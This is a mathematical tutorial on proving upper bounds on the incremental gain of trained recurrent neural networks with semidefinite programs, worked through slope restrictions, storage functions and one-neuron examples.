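# Semidefinite bounds on the incremental gain of trained recurrent networks

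## Recurrent networks, input changes and semidefinite programs

A recurrent neural network is a model that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state h, from each step to the next. At step t the network combines the previous hidden state with the current input u_t, and the new hidden state determines the output y_t:

h_t = φ(W h_{t-1} + U u_t + b),  y_t = C h_t.

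The matrices W, U and C and the vector b hold the weights, which are learned during training and then stay fixed. The activation function φ acts on each entry of its input vector separately. Two common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. The network uses the same weights at every step, so it can process sequences of any length.

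Such a network can work as a classifier or a predictor. A classifier takes in a whole sequence, such as a heartbeat recording, and its last output contains one score per class; the class with the highest score is the decision. A predictor gives an output at every step, such as a forecast of the next sensor reading. Engineers use predictors in system identification, i.e. learning a model of a machine or process from its recorded inputs and outputs. For example, *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (Manchester, Revay and Wang, 2021) fits recurrent models to vibration measurements from an F-16 aircraft.

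The smallest useful example has a single hidden number:

h_t = φ(a h_{t-1} + u_t),  y_t = h_t.

Here W is the number a, U and C are both 1, and b is zero. The value of a sets how much of the past carries over at each step. With a = 0.5 the effect of an input soon fades, while with a = 0.99 traces of it last for hundreds of steps. This small example shows most of the difficulties that arise in larger networks, and its answers are simple enough to check by hand.

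### How far a changed input can move the output

Sensors add noise, and an attacker may alter an input on purpose. Manchester and colleagues point to experiments in which small changes to the input of a recurrent network produced dramatic changes in its output. The usual measure of this sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, to which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, devote a whole survey. For a function f it is the smallest K such that

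‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖ for every pair x, x′,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length of a vector. The function 3x has Lipschitz constant 3. The function x² has none, since its graph gets steeper without end.

The ℓ2 norm extends Euclidean length to whole sequences. It is the square root of the sequence's energy, which is the sum over time of the squared Euclidean lengths of its items. A change of 0.1 at each of a hundred steps has energy 1, as does a single change of size 1. The incremental gain is essentially the Lipschitz constant of the map from input sequences to output sequences under this norm, with one value covering sequences of every length.

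Randomly perturbing the input many times and recording the largest amplification can badly underestimate the incremental gain. In the small example, suppose that a = 0.99 and that the hidden state stays well above zero, so ReLU passes everything through unchanged. Independent random noise on each of 1,000 inputs typically produces an output change with about 7 times the ℓ2 norm of the noise. Adding the same small constant to every input produces an amplification of about 92. The noise terms largely cancel in the hidden state, while the constant accumulates, and no realistic number of random draws would produce an amplification near 92.

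A gradient-based search would find the bad direction in a case this simple. In a network with hundreds of hidden units, it may stop at a local maximum. Even a good search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case amplification, because untried inputs could produce a larger one. Manchester and colleagues use local search this way, to see how far a proved upper bound lies above the worst case found.

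Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for feedforward networks, in which signals pass through a series of layers without a loop, so the worst-case computing time is believed to grow very quickly with network size. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) therefore look for upper bounds in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*. The bound that needs the least computation is the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which the layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, but they note that it can be quite loose for deep networks. Semidefinite programs give tighter bounds but need more computation.

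Recurrent networks are harder to bound because their input sequences can have any length. We can write out ten steps of a recurrent network as a ten-layer feedforward network and bound its amplification, but that bound covers only ten steps, and each further length needs its own check. In the small example with ReLU, the largest possible amplification over ten steps is about 6.4 for a = 0.99 and about 6.7 for a = 1. We can't tell from these two figures that the amplification stays below 1/(1 − a) = 100 at every length for a = 0.99 but grows without limit for a = 1, reaching 64 by step 100. Any finite list of checks leaves longer sequences unproved, so a guarantee for every length needs an argument about a single step that applies equally to all steps.

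### The slope restriction

Such an argument needs some fact about the activation function that is true wherever the two runs happen to be. The fact in general use is the slope restriction: for any two different numbers v and v′,

0 ≤ (φ(v) − φ(v′)) / (v − v′) ≤ 1.

In words, when the activation's input changes, its output moves in the same direction or stays put, and never moves further than the input. ReLU satisfies this. The ratio of output change to input change is 1 if both inputs are positive, 0 if both are negative, and in between if they have opposite signs. For example, going from −1 to 2 changes the input by 3 and the output by 2. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and falls towards 0 on either side, so its ratio also lies between 0 and 1. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, is flatter still. Earlier papers gave its Lipschitz constant as 1, which Luo and colleagues correct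 to 1/4. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, does not satisfy the condition because its slope is slightly negative for some negative inputs.

The restriction discards nearly everything about the shape of φ. Any bound that rests on it alone must hold for ReLU, for tanh and for the least favourable function with slopes between 0 and 1, whether or not the network contains that function. This is one reason why a bound can exceed the true gain. What the restriction offers in return is a convenient algebraic form. If Δv is the change in an activation's input and Δw the change in its output, it is the same as

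Δw (Δv − Δw) ≥ 0,

an inequality with only squares and products of two changes in it. Matrices can handle inequalities of that type.

### How a matrix proves an inequality

A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every vector z. Equivalently, all its eigenvalues are nonnegative, which a computer can check directly instead of testing infinitely many vectors.

One step of the small network with a = 1/2 shows what this buys. Let x be the difference between the previous hidden states of two runs and u the difference between their current inputs. The numbers that enter the activation then differ by x/2 + u. The task is to find the smallest g for which

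(x/2 + u)² ≤ x²/2 + g u² for all x and u.

Expanding the square and collecting everything on one side gives x²/4 − xu + (g − 1)u² ≥ 0. The left-hand side equals zᵀMz, where z is the vector with entries x and u, and

```
M  =  |  1/4     −1/2   |
      | −1/2     g − 1  |
```

A symmetric 2-by-2 matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its diagonal entries and its determinant are all nonnegative. The determinant here is (g − 1)/4 − 1/4, so the condition is g ≥ 2. At g = 2 the expression is the perfect square (x/2 − u)², which is never negative. At g = 1.9 the inequality fails for x = 2 and u = 1, where the left side is 4 and the right side is 3.9. Checking three numbers is therefore enough to determine whether the inequality holds for every x and u. When it does, it holds at every step of a sequence, so it can be summed over any number of steps.

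M is a fixed matrix plus the unknown g times another fixed matrix. A linear matrix inequality (LMI) requires a matrix of this form, with any number of unknowns, to be positive semidefinite. Some works reverse the sign, and some require strictly positive eigenvalues, as *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) does in its definition. A semidefinite program (SDP) minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to one or more LMIs. "Minimise g such that M is positive semidefinite" is a small SDP, and its answer is 2.

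The coefficient 1/2 in front of x² was arbitrary, and an SDP can treat it as a second unknown p. The top left entry of M becomes p − 1/4, which still has the permitted form. For p = 1 the smallest possible g drops to 4/3, so a tighter allowance for the input requires a looser one for the hidden state. The programs for real networks contain thousands of such trade-offs, and the solver resolves them all together. This is reliable because the values that satisfy an LMI form a convex set, on which every local minimum of a linear function is global. Rounding errors aside, any values that satisfy the LMI give a valid bound, though perhaps not the best one, even if the solver stops early.

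For linear systems, which have no φ, control engineers have long had an exact test of this kind, the Bounded Real Lemma (summarised in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*). It gives an LMI that has a solution exactly when the system is stable and its gain is below a chosen γ. A recurrent network differs from a linear system only in its activations. The slope restriction brings these into the same LMI, but the test is then no longer exact.

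### Origins of the method

The idea of measuring a system by its effect on differences between inputs comes from the control theorist George Zames, whose MIT doctoral thesis, *Nonlinear operators of system analysis*, dates from August 1960. *The Legacy of George Zames* (1998), a memorial by friends and colleagues, counts the thesis's definition of a system's gain among its most original steps. In *Graphical Nonlinear System Analysis*, Chaffey, Forni and Sepulchre (2021) also credit Zames with the incremental gain. They explain that how strongly a nonlinear system amplifies a signal generally depends on the signal, so a worst case over all inputs is needed.

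The abstract of the best-known statement of input-output stability theory does not use the term "incremental gain". In that abstract, Zames (1966), *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems*, describes three theorems on when a feedback loop is bounded, the first of which requires the gain around the loop to be less than one, and adds that analogous results hold for "continuity". Later authors call this kind of continuity incremental finite-gain stability, as *Soft and Hard Scaled Relative Graphs for Nonlinear Feedback Stability* (2025) explains.

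Accounts differ on how much the field then used incremental analysis. According to *On the incremental form of dissipativity* (2022), it dominated work on feedback systems in the 1960s and 1970s and declined only afterwards. Chaffey and colleagues write that comparison with the zero input has dominated since the early days, and Fromion and Scorletti (2005), in *Connecting nonlinear incremental Lyapunov stability with the linearizations Lyapunov stability*, likewise found that most input-output results ensured only boundedness. On either account, incremental analysis was the less common approach by the time control theorists turned to neural networks.

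Suykens and Vandewalle (1995), in *Global asymptotic stability criteria for multilayer recurrent neural networks*, described such networks as alternating linear and nonlinear operations. They assumed that the nonlinear operations satisfy a sector condition, which limits the ratio of an activation's output to its input. This condition compares each value with zero rather than with its value in a second run. Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor (1997), in *NLq theory*, used similar conditions both to check a model's stability and to impose it. Chu (1996), in *Control of systems with repeated scalar nonlinearities*, studied linear systems in which every hidden number passes through the same odd function with Lipschitz constant 1. These include the tanh network but not ReLU networks, because ReLU is not odd. Chu and Glover (1999), in *Bounds of the induced norm and model reduction errors*, then gave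 linear matrix inequalities (LMIs) that bound the ordinary gain of these systems, which measures a single run against zero, but not their incremental gain. By then standard software could solve such problems, and Steil and Ritter (1999), in *Maximisation of stability ranges for recurrent neural networks subject to on-line adaptation*, used it to find the widest range over which a network's weights can vary while the network stays stable.

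The incremental form returned in work on feedforward networks. In 2019 Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues published LipSDP, a semidefinite program that describes the activations by quadratic constraints and bounds the Lipschitz constant of a trained network. In 2021 Manchester and colleagues called its bound the tightest then known. Revay, Wang and Manchester extended the approach to recurrent networks in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), which gives an LMI that guarantees a chosen incremental gain. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) derives such an LMI for feedback loops that contain a neural network.

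The 2020 work aimed to train networks that satisfy a bound from the start, which is harder than analysing a trained network. During training, both the weights and the coefficients with which the solver combines the activation constraints are unknown. Products of the two make the problem non-convex, and the model has to take an unusual form to avoid them. Once the weights are fixed, every product contains at most one unknown, so this difficulty does not arise.

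## What the incremental gain measures

Take two runs of one network, with input sequences u and u′ and starting states h_0 and h_0′. Let Δu_t, Δh_t and Δy_t be the differences between the runs at step t. The network has an incremental gain of at most γ if

‖Δy_1‖² + … + ‖Δy_T‖² ≤ γ² (‖Δu_1‖² + … + ‖Δu_T‖²) + d(h_0, h_0′)

for every pair of input sequences, every pair of starting states and every length T. The offset d is never negative, and it is zero when the two starting states agree. The incremental gain itself is the smallest γ that works. For two runs from the same state the offset vanishes, which leaves the Lipschitz condition introduced earlier, with both sides squared.

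*A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* defines the gain this way. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* does too, but with γ in place of the γ² in the inequality above, so a gain of 2 appears there as γ = 4. Some control theorists, including Waitman, Massioni and colleagues (2016) in *Incremental analysis of nonlinear systems with efficient methods for piecewise-affine systems*, compare only the total energies over infinite time. The two definitions are equivalent for runs that start from the same state. Setting both inputs to zero after step T recovers the inequality for that T, because the input change then has no energy beyond T and the output energy up to T cannot exceed the total.

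The offset accounts for differences that were there before the first input arrived. In the network with one hidden number and a = 1/2, it can be the squared difference between the starting states. By the slope restriction, |Δh_t| is at most |Δh_{t−1}/2 + Δu_t|. The matrix inequality worked out earlier, with g = 2, therefore gives

Δh_t² ≤ Δh_{t−1}²/2 + 2Δu_t²

at every step. Adding up T steps and collecting the state terms on the left leaves

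Δh_1² + … + Δh_T² ≤ 4 (Δu_1² + … + Δu_T²) + Δh_0²,

which is the definition with γ = 2. No smaller γ works, because a small constant change to a large constant input comes out almost doubled over a long sequence.

### Why biases drop out

The vector that enters the activations at step t is v_t = W h_{t−1} + U u_t + b. Both runs have the same b, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

Δv_t = W Δh_{t−1} + U Δu_t.

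A bias at the output would cancel in the same way. The biases can still influence the true gain, because they affect where on its curve each activation operates. A ReLU unit with a negative bias, no direct input and only negative weights from other ReLU units never switches on, so it passes no change along. With a large positive bias, the same unit could pass changes along in full. The slope restriction holds at every point of the curve, so a bound based only on that restriction doesn't depend on b and is the same in both cases.

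Biases cause more trouble when we compare a single run with zero. If a = 1/2 and b = 1, the one-neuron network with no input climbs from 0 towards 2. Its output energy grows without bound while its input energy is zero, so their ratio is not finite. We could measure from the resting value 2 instead, but every other constant input has its own resting value, and with a = 1 and b = 1 the network has no resting value at zero input. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* gives this as its reason for studying pairs of runs.

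### Ordinary gain and incremental gain

The ordinary gain is the smallest γ for which every run from the zero state has output energy at most γ² times its input energy. *Control Contraction Metrics, Robust Control and Observer Duality* (2014) explains that the ordinary gain is defined relative to one "favored" solution, usually the origin, whereas the incremental gain must hold around all solutions. In a linear system the difference between two runs is itself a run, so the two gains are equal, as *Linear Parameter-Varying Control of Nonlinear Systems based on Incremental Stability* (Koelewijn, Tóth and Nijmeijer, 2019) notes. They can differ in a system with just one ReLU.

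Let a = −0.5, so that

h_t = ReLU(−0.5 h_{t−1} + u_t),  y_t = h_t,  h_0 = 0.

ReLU never returns a negative number, so −0.5 h_{t−1} is never positive. Hence h_t never exceeds the positive part of u_t, and the output energy never exceeds the input energy. An input of 1 followed by zeros produces an identical output, so the ordinary gain is exactly 1.

Now feed the network a constant input of 10, and in a second run let the input alternate between 11 and 9.

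| Step | Input, run 1 | Input, run 2 | Output, run 1 | Output, run 2 | Output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 7.5 | 9.25 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | 6.25 | 4.375 | −1.875 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | 6.875 | 8.8125 | 1.9375 |

The large constant keeps the neuron active, so ReLU leaves its argument unchanged and the changes follow Δh_t = −0.5 Δh_{t−1} + Δu_t. The input change alternates in sign, and the factor −0.5 flips the sign of the previous state change, so the two terms always add. The output change approaches 2 in size. In ℓ2 norm, the amplification is 1.83 after ten steps and 1.98 after a hundred. The amplification cannot exceed 2, because the inequality used for a = 1/2 also holds with the sign of Δh_{t−1} reversed. The incremental gain is therefore 2, twice the ordinary gain.

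The incremental gain can exceed the ordinary gain by any amount. With a = −0.99, the ordinary gain is still 1 and the incremental gain is 100. At a = −1 and below, the ordinary gain remains 1 but no finite incremental gain exists. The section "When a trained network has no finite bound" discusses this case.

A bound on the ordinary gain does not certify robustness to changed inputs. Both runs in the table satisfy such a bound, but it implies very little about their difference. By the triangle inequality, the norm of the output change is at most the sum of the two output norms, which is at most the sum of the two input norms. Over a hundred steps that sum is about 200, while the input change has norm 10, so the ordinary gain only guarantees an amplification below about 20. Raising the constant input from 10 to 1,000 makes the guarantee a hundred times worse, although the true amplification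 stays the same.

The same problem arises in feedback control. In *Toward nonlinear tracking and rejection using LPV control*, Scorletti, Fromion and de Hillerin (2015) designed a controller that guaranteed a small ordinary gain for a nonlinear plant, but in simulation the output did not settle on a constant reference. A controller designed for incremental gain met the specification. In a second example, a loop with a finite ordinary gain received the input sin(2t) and settled into different steady oscillations depending on its initial state, which a finite incremental gain rules out. Koelewijn and colleagues compared the two kinds of design on a Duffing oscillator, a standard model of a nonlinear spring, and the incremental design again tracked its reference and rejected disturbances better.

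If zero input from the zero state gives zero output, the incremental gain is never smaller than the ordinary gain. Using that run as one member of the pair reduces the incremental inequality to the ordinary one.

### The change in one output

Some users care about one output only, such as the last output of a classifier. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, therefore bound a constant for each step:

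L_t = the largest possible value of ‖Δy_t‖ / ‖(Δu_1, …, Δu_t)‖.

They then take the largest L_t up to the length of interest. (Their programs also count a change in the starting state as part of the input change, which makes no difference to the argument here.)

In an appendix, Hamelbeck and Schiffer give another reason for preferring L_t. A recurrent network is causal, meaning that no output depends on later inputs. Dividing the energy of all output changes by the energy of all input changes still counts later input changes in the denominator, which they argue makes early outputs look less sensitive than they are. In their two-step example, the input changes are (4, 3) and the output changes are (5, 0). The ratio is 5/5 = 1.0 for the whole sequence and 5/4 = 1.25 for the first step alone.

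Both figures are correct, but they are ratios for one fixed perturbation. A Lipschitz constant is the supremum over all perturbations, including (4, 0). The first output depends only on the first input, so it still changes by 5. The ratio for the whole sequence is therefore at least 5/4, however much the second output changes.

The same argument works in general. For any t, if two inputs are arbitrary up to step t and agree afterwards, the energy of their difference is the input energy used to define L_t. By causality, the later inputs do not affect Δy_t, and the energy of all output changes is at least ‖Δy_t‖². The constant for the whole sequence is therefore at least L_t for every t. The incremental gain covers sequences of every length, so it is at least as large as the sensitivity L_t of any single step.

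It can overstate it considerably. In the one-neuron network with the neuron active, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

L_t = √(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^{2(t−1)}).

For a = −0.5 this approaches 1.15, against an incremental gain of 2, and for a = 0.99 it approaches 7.1, against 100. The gain is larger because one input change can disturb hundreds of outputs, and the gain includes all of them. Over N steps the sequence constant lies between the largest L_t and √N times the largest L_t. Hamelbeck and Schiffer's choice is good when only one output matters, because L_t is sharper for that output. The incremental gain is the relevant measure for a predictor whose errors add up over time.

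### Contraction

The incremental gain concerns two runs with different inputs. Contraction concerns two runs with the same input and different starting states. In the definition that Manchester and colleagues use, a network is contracting if there are constants K and α < 1 such that

‖h_t − h_t′‖ ≤ K αᵗ ‖h_0 − h_0′‖

for all starting states and every common input. Bounded states are not enough for this. Manchester and colleagues point out that a network with sigmoid activations always stays within fixed limits, yet inside them it can be chaotic, with nearby runs rapidly moving apart.

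*BoBDeLaN* (2026), which uses recurrent models in robot control, notes that contraction alone does not quantify sensitivity to different inputs. For example, if we multiply the input matrix U by 1,000, the effect of the starting state decays exactly as fast as before, but the incremental gain is 1,000 times larger.

Contraction does guarantee that the gain is finite for the networks considered here, provided K and α are the same for all inputs. To see this, start two runs from the same state and turn u into u′ one step at a time. Write ‖U‖ and ‖C‖ for the largest factors by which these matrices can stretch a vector. Altering only u_k moves the hidden state at step k by at most ‖U‖ ‖Δu_k‖, since the activations never enlarge a change. After step k the inputs agree again, so contraction shrinks the difference by a further factor α at each step, up to the constant K. Adding the effects of all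 the alterations gives

‖Δh_t‖ ≤ K ‖U‖ (‖Δu_t‖ + α ‖Δu_{t−1}‖ + α² ‖Δu_{t−2}‖ + …).

Each term in the bracket is a delayed and shrunken copy of the input change. The ℓ2 norms of these copies add up to at most 1/(1 − α) times the norm of the input change. Hence

incremental gain ≤ K ‖C‖ ‖U‖ / (1 − α).

When the largest stretching factor ‖W‖ of the recurrent matrix is below 1, we can take K = 1 and α = ‖W‖. Hamelbeck and Schiffer imposed this condition when they trained their test networks. For the one-neuron network, these values give 1/(1 − |a|), which is the exact gain. For larger networks, requiring ‖W‖ < 1 is often stricter than necessary, and *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) derives sharper LMI conditions, including for activations that satisfy the slope restriction.

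The reverse implication needs extra assumptions. If the gain is finite and two runs receive the same input, the definition limits the energy of their output difference to the offset d(h_0, h_0′), so the outputs must converge, but the hidden states may not. For example, the one-neuron network could have a second unit, h_t = ReLU(h_{t−1}), that copies its own previous value and affects neither the first unit nor the output. The incremental gain would be the same, but the second unit would keep any positive starting value forever.

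Waitman and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring observability, meaning that a difference in hidden states eventually shows in the output, and reachability, meaning that inputs can drive the system to every state. Under suitable versions of both conditions, they prove for continuous-time systems that a finite incremental gain makes runs with a common input converge, though not necessarily at an exponential rate. For discrete time, *The behaviour of incrementally stable discrete time systems* (Fromion and Scorletti, 1999) proves only that runs with the same input stay close together if they start close together, again under a condition that excludes superfluous states.

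Reachability also justifies the offset in the definition. Waitman and colleagues restate a theorem for the case where the inequality is known to hold only for pairs of runs from one common starting state. If inputs can reach every state from there, a storage function S(h, h′) exists that vanishes when h = h′ and accounts for past input change not yet seen in the output. Its starting value can serve as the offset d. Without reachability, finding a storage function still proves the gain bound, but a system with a finite gain may not have a storage function.

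The LMI in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* is a strict inequality, and any solution proves contraction as well as a gain bound. The LMI therefore has no solution for the network with the extra copying unit, even though that network has finite gain. Deleting the unit, which does not affect the output, removes this cause of infeasibility.

### Linearisation along a run

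The definition involves every pair of runs, close together or far apart. For smooth activations, it is enough to study very small changes around every single run. Such changes follow the equations

δh_t = D_t (W δh_{t−1} + U δu_t),  δy_t = C δh_t,

where D_t is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of each activation at its current input. This is the linearisation of the network along the run. It is a linear system whose coefficients vary over time, and it has an ordinary gain. The incremental gain of the network equals the largest gain among its linearisations.

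Koelewijn and colleagues credit this theorem to a 2003 paper by Fromion and Scorletti on gain scheduling, which controls a nonlinear system with a family of linear controllers. They state it for continuous-time systems whose equations have continuous first derivatives, with bounded derivatives along each run and inputs of finite energy. The linearisations must cover every such input and every permitted starting state.

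Scorletti and colleagues call this result the mean value theorem in norm. To prove it, we move from u to u′ along a straight line in many small steps. Each step changes the output by almost exactly what the linearisation at that point predicts, so the norm of the output change is at most the largest linearised gain times the length of the step. The step lengths add up to ‖u − u′‖, so the triangle inequality gives the bound for the whole move. Conversely, every linearised gain is the limit of amplifications between pairs of ever closer runs, so none can exceed the incremental gain.

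In discrete time the argument needs only ordinary calculus. Over T steps, the network is a function from one finite list of numbers to another, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which its matrix of derivatives, taken at any input, can stretch a vector. The incremental gain is the supremum of these constants over all T. The theorem as stated excludes ReLU, which is not differentiable at zero. Over a fixed number of steps, however, a ReLU network is continuous and made of finitely many linear pieces, so the straight-line argument still works when applied piece by piece.

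For a = −0.5, the entry D_t is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. A zero erases the accumulated change, so the gain is largest, at 2, when the neuron stays active throughout the run. The ordinary gain does not reach 2 because keeping the neuron active requires large inputs, and their energy is included in its denominator.

Linearising only at resting points is not enough. Consider two ReLU units, each with its own input, and the recurrent matrix

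```
W  =  |  0.9    1.0  |
      | −1.5   −0.9  |
```

At a resting point, each unit stays either on or off. The linearised system is stable in all four combinations, with eigenvalues of at most 0.9 in size. If the inputs alternate between (0, 0) and (−20, 25) so that the state alternates between (10, 0) and (0, 10), a small change in the first unit passes to the second with a factor of −1.5 and returns to the first with a factor of 1. The change grows in size by half every two steps and is 58 times as large after twenty steps. Tests with constant inputs would not detect this growth.

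For contraction, Fromion and Scorletti proved in 2005 that runs from a convex set of starting states converge exponentially to one another if and only if all the linearisations along them are exponentially stable.

The theorem makes lower bounds easy to obtain, because the largest stretching factor of the matrix of derivatives along any single run is a lower bound. An upper bound has to cover all runs. A network of 100 ReLU units has 2^1000 conceivable on-off patterns over just ten steps, and it is hard to determine which of them an input can produce. Koelewijn and colleagues avoid the corresponding problem in control by replacing state-dependent coefficients with parameters that may take any value in a convex set. For a recurrent network, this means letting every slope in D_t take any value between 0 and 1 at every step. The resulting family of linearisations contains all the true ones,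 so a bound on its gain is also a bound on the incremental gain. It also contains linearisations that no input can produce, and these can make the bound larger than the incremental gain.

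## From activation slopes to a matrix inequality

A semidefinite program can bound the gain of all linearisations with slopes between 0 and 1 at once. It can be derived by comparing two runs over only a single step and keeping track of how that step affects later ones.

### The increments in feedback with the activations

Let w_t = φ(v_t) be the outputs of the activations at step t. In the networks considered here these outputs are the new hidden state, so the increments satisfy

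Δv_t = W Δh_{t−1} + U Δu_t,  Δh_t = Δw_t,  Δy_t = C Δh_t.

All three equations are linear and exact, and the only nonlinearity is in the relation between Δv_t and Δw_t. *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* describes this as a loop in which a linear system sends Δv to the activations and they return Δw. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, trace this split to the Lurye decomposition of classical stability theory, which separates a nonlinear element from the linear system around it.

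For neuron i, the slope restriction is Δw_i (Δv_i − Δw_i) ≥ 0. This is the same as saying that Δw_i equals Δv_i times some number between 0 and 1, so it describes the family of slopes exactly. A network with n neurons has n such inequalities at each step. If we multiply each by a weight λ_i ≥ 0 and add them up, the result is still true:

Δwᵀ Λ (Δv − Δw) ≥ 0,

where Λ is the diagonal matrix with entries λ_1, …, λ_n. This matrix is the multiplier. (The next section considers multipliers with more entries.)

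The weights matter because adding inequalities loses information. Suppose Δv = (2, 1) and Δw = (1, 1.5). The second neuron breaks the slope restriction, since its output changes by more than its input. With equal weights the sum is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the combined inequality does not exclude this impossible case. Weights of 1 and 2 do exclude it, because the sum becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. No single set of weights excludes every impossible case, but the program only needs to exclude those that would violate the gain bound, and the solver looks for weights that do this.

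### The storage function

The simplest way to prove a gain of γ would be to show ‖Δy_t‖² ≤ γ² ‖Δu_t‖² at every step. This fails for any network with a memory, because the output can still be changing after the inputs have become equal again. A storage function covers these delayed effects:

V(Δh) = Δhᵀ P Δh,

with P a positive semidefinite matrix, so that V is never negative. Instead of the simple inequality, we ask for

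V(Δh_t) − V(Δh_{t−1}) + ‖Δy_t‖² ≤ γ² ‖Δu_t‖²

at every step. Control theorists call this a dissipation inequality. The output energy at step t may exceed γ² times the input energy, but only if the storage falls by at least the excess.

Adding up steps 1 to T makes the intermediate storage terms cancel, since each V(Δh_t) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

V(Δh_T) + ‖Δy_1‖² + … + ‖Δy_T‖² ≤ γ² (‖Δu_1‖² + … + ‖Δu_T‖²) + V(Δh_0).

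The first term is nonnegative, so we can drop it. The rest is the definition of an incremental gain of at most γ, with V(Δh_0) as the offset for different starting states.

For the one-neuron network with a = 0.5, doubling the earlier inequality Δh_t² ≤ Δh_{t−1}²/2 + 2Δu_t² gives Δh_t² + Δy_t² ≤ Δh_{t−1}² + 4Δu_t², which is the dissipation inequality with P = 1 and γ² = 4. The table shows an active neuron in two runs whose inputs differ by 1 for three steps and then agree.

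| Step | Δu | Δh | New storage | Output energy | Storage and output together | Allowance: old storage + 4Δu² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.75 | 3.06 | 3.06 | 6.13 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.53 | 3.06 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.4375 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.77 |

At steps 4 and 5 the inputs are equal, and the stored amount covers the whole output change. While the input difference stays at 1, the allowance gets tighter at each step. If the difference stayed at 1 forever, Δh would approach 2 and both sides would approach 8.

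A quadratic V is a convenient choice because it leads to an LMI. For linear systems, this choice loses no generality in deciding whether a storage function exists. *Standard versus Bounded Real Lemma with infinite-dimensional state space II* (2018) recalls that if a finite-dimensional linear system without superfluous states has any storage function, then the smallest and the largest ones are quadratic. Recurrent networks have no such guarantee, and a more complicated function of the state difference might prove a smaller upper bound on the gain.

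### The inequality in full

The dissipation inequality only has to hold for combinations of Δh_{t−1}, Δh_t and Δu_t that two runs can produce. If we treated Δh_t as arbitrary, the terms ΔhᵀPΔh + ‖CΔh‖² could grow without limit while the inputs agreed, and the inequality would fail unless C were zero. Hamelbeck and Schiffer make the same observation about their own program.

The slope restriction ties Δh_t to the other two. To use it, we add twice the combined activation inequality to the dissipation inequality and require

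V(Δh_t) − V(Δh_{t−1}) + ‖C Δh_t‖² − γ² ‖Δu_t‖² + 2 Δh_tᵀ Λ (W Δh_{t−1} + U Δu_t − Δh_t) ≤ 0

for all vectors Δh_{t−1}, Δh_t and Δu_t whatsoever. For two real runs the added term is nonnegative, so the other terms must add up to zero or less, which is the dissipation inequality. For impossible combinations the added term can be negative, and that is what makes the requirement achievable. Manchester and colleagues explain this device, known in robust control as the S-procedure, as replacing a conditional statement, which is hard to check, with an unconditional one.

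The left-hand side is a quadratic form in the stacked vector (Δh_{t−1}, Δh_t, Δu_t). It is never positive exactly when its matrix is negative semidefinite:

```
|  −P          WᵀΛ            0    |
|  ΛW     P + CᵀC − 2Λ       ΛU    |   ⪯  0
|  0           UᵀΛ         −γ²I    |
```

The symbol ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The factor 2 in front of the activation term only keeps fractions out of the matrix. The weights W, U and C are fixed after training, so every entry is linear in the unknowns P, Λ and γ², apart from the constant CᵀC. Minimising γ² subject to this LMI is therefore a semidefinite program, and the square root of any feasible γ² is a proved bound on the incremental gain. We do not have to impose the sign conditions on P and Λ separately, because a negative semidefinite matrix has negative semidefinite diagonal blocks. The top left block makes P positive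 semidefinite, and the diagonal of the middle block then makes every λ_i nonnegative.

The weights are the same at every step, so the matrix does not depend on t or T. One choice of P and Λ therefore proves the dissipation inequality for every step, and the inequality can be summed over any number of steps. For 100 hidden units and 10 inputs, the matrix has 210 rows and the program has 5,151 unknowns, nearly all of them entries of P. Neither number depends on the sequence length, whereas a program for an unrolled network grows with it.

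Several published programs contain this one or closely resemble it. The LMI in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* includes an extra matrix that makes training convex. If we set that matrix equal to P, read the output from the updated state and rescale by γ, we get the strict form of the inequality above. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* covers a feedforward network of any depth in a loop with a linear system. A recurrent network is the case with one layer and a linear system that only passes the layer's output to the next step. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also minimise γ² subject to an LMI with these ingredients, but their constraints describe the values in a single run rather than the differences between two runs, so they bound the ordinary gain.

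### The one-neuron network by hand

With a = 0.5, the matrices W, U and C are the numbers 0.5, 1 and 1. Choosing P = 1, Λ = 2 and γ² = 4 gives

```
|  −1    1    0  |
|   1   −2    2  |
|   0    2   −4  |
```

Write x for the old state difference, w for the new one and d for the input difference. The quadratic form of this matrix is

−x² + 2xw − 2w² + 4wd − 4d² = −(x − w)² − (w − 2d)².

A sum of negative squares is never positive, so the choice is feasible and γ = 2 is a proved bound. For ReLU this is the true incremental gain found earlier, 1/(1 − a), so no feasible γ can be smaller. The worst case occurs where both squares vanish, at x = w = 2d, i.e. when the state difference has stopped changing and is twice the input difference.

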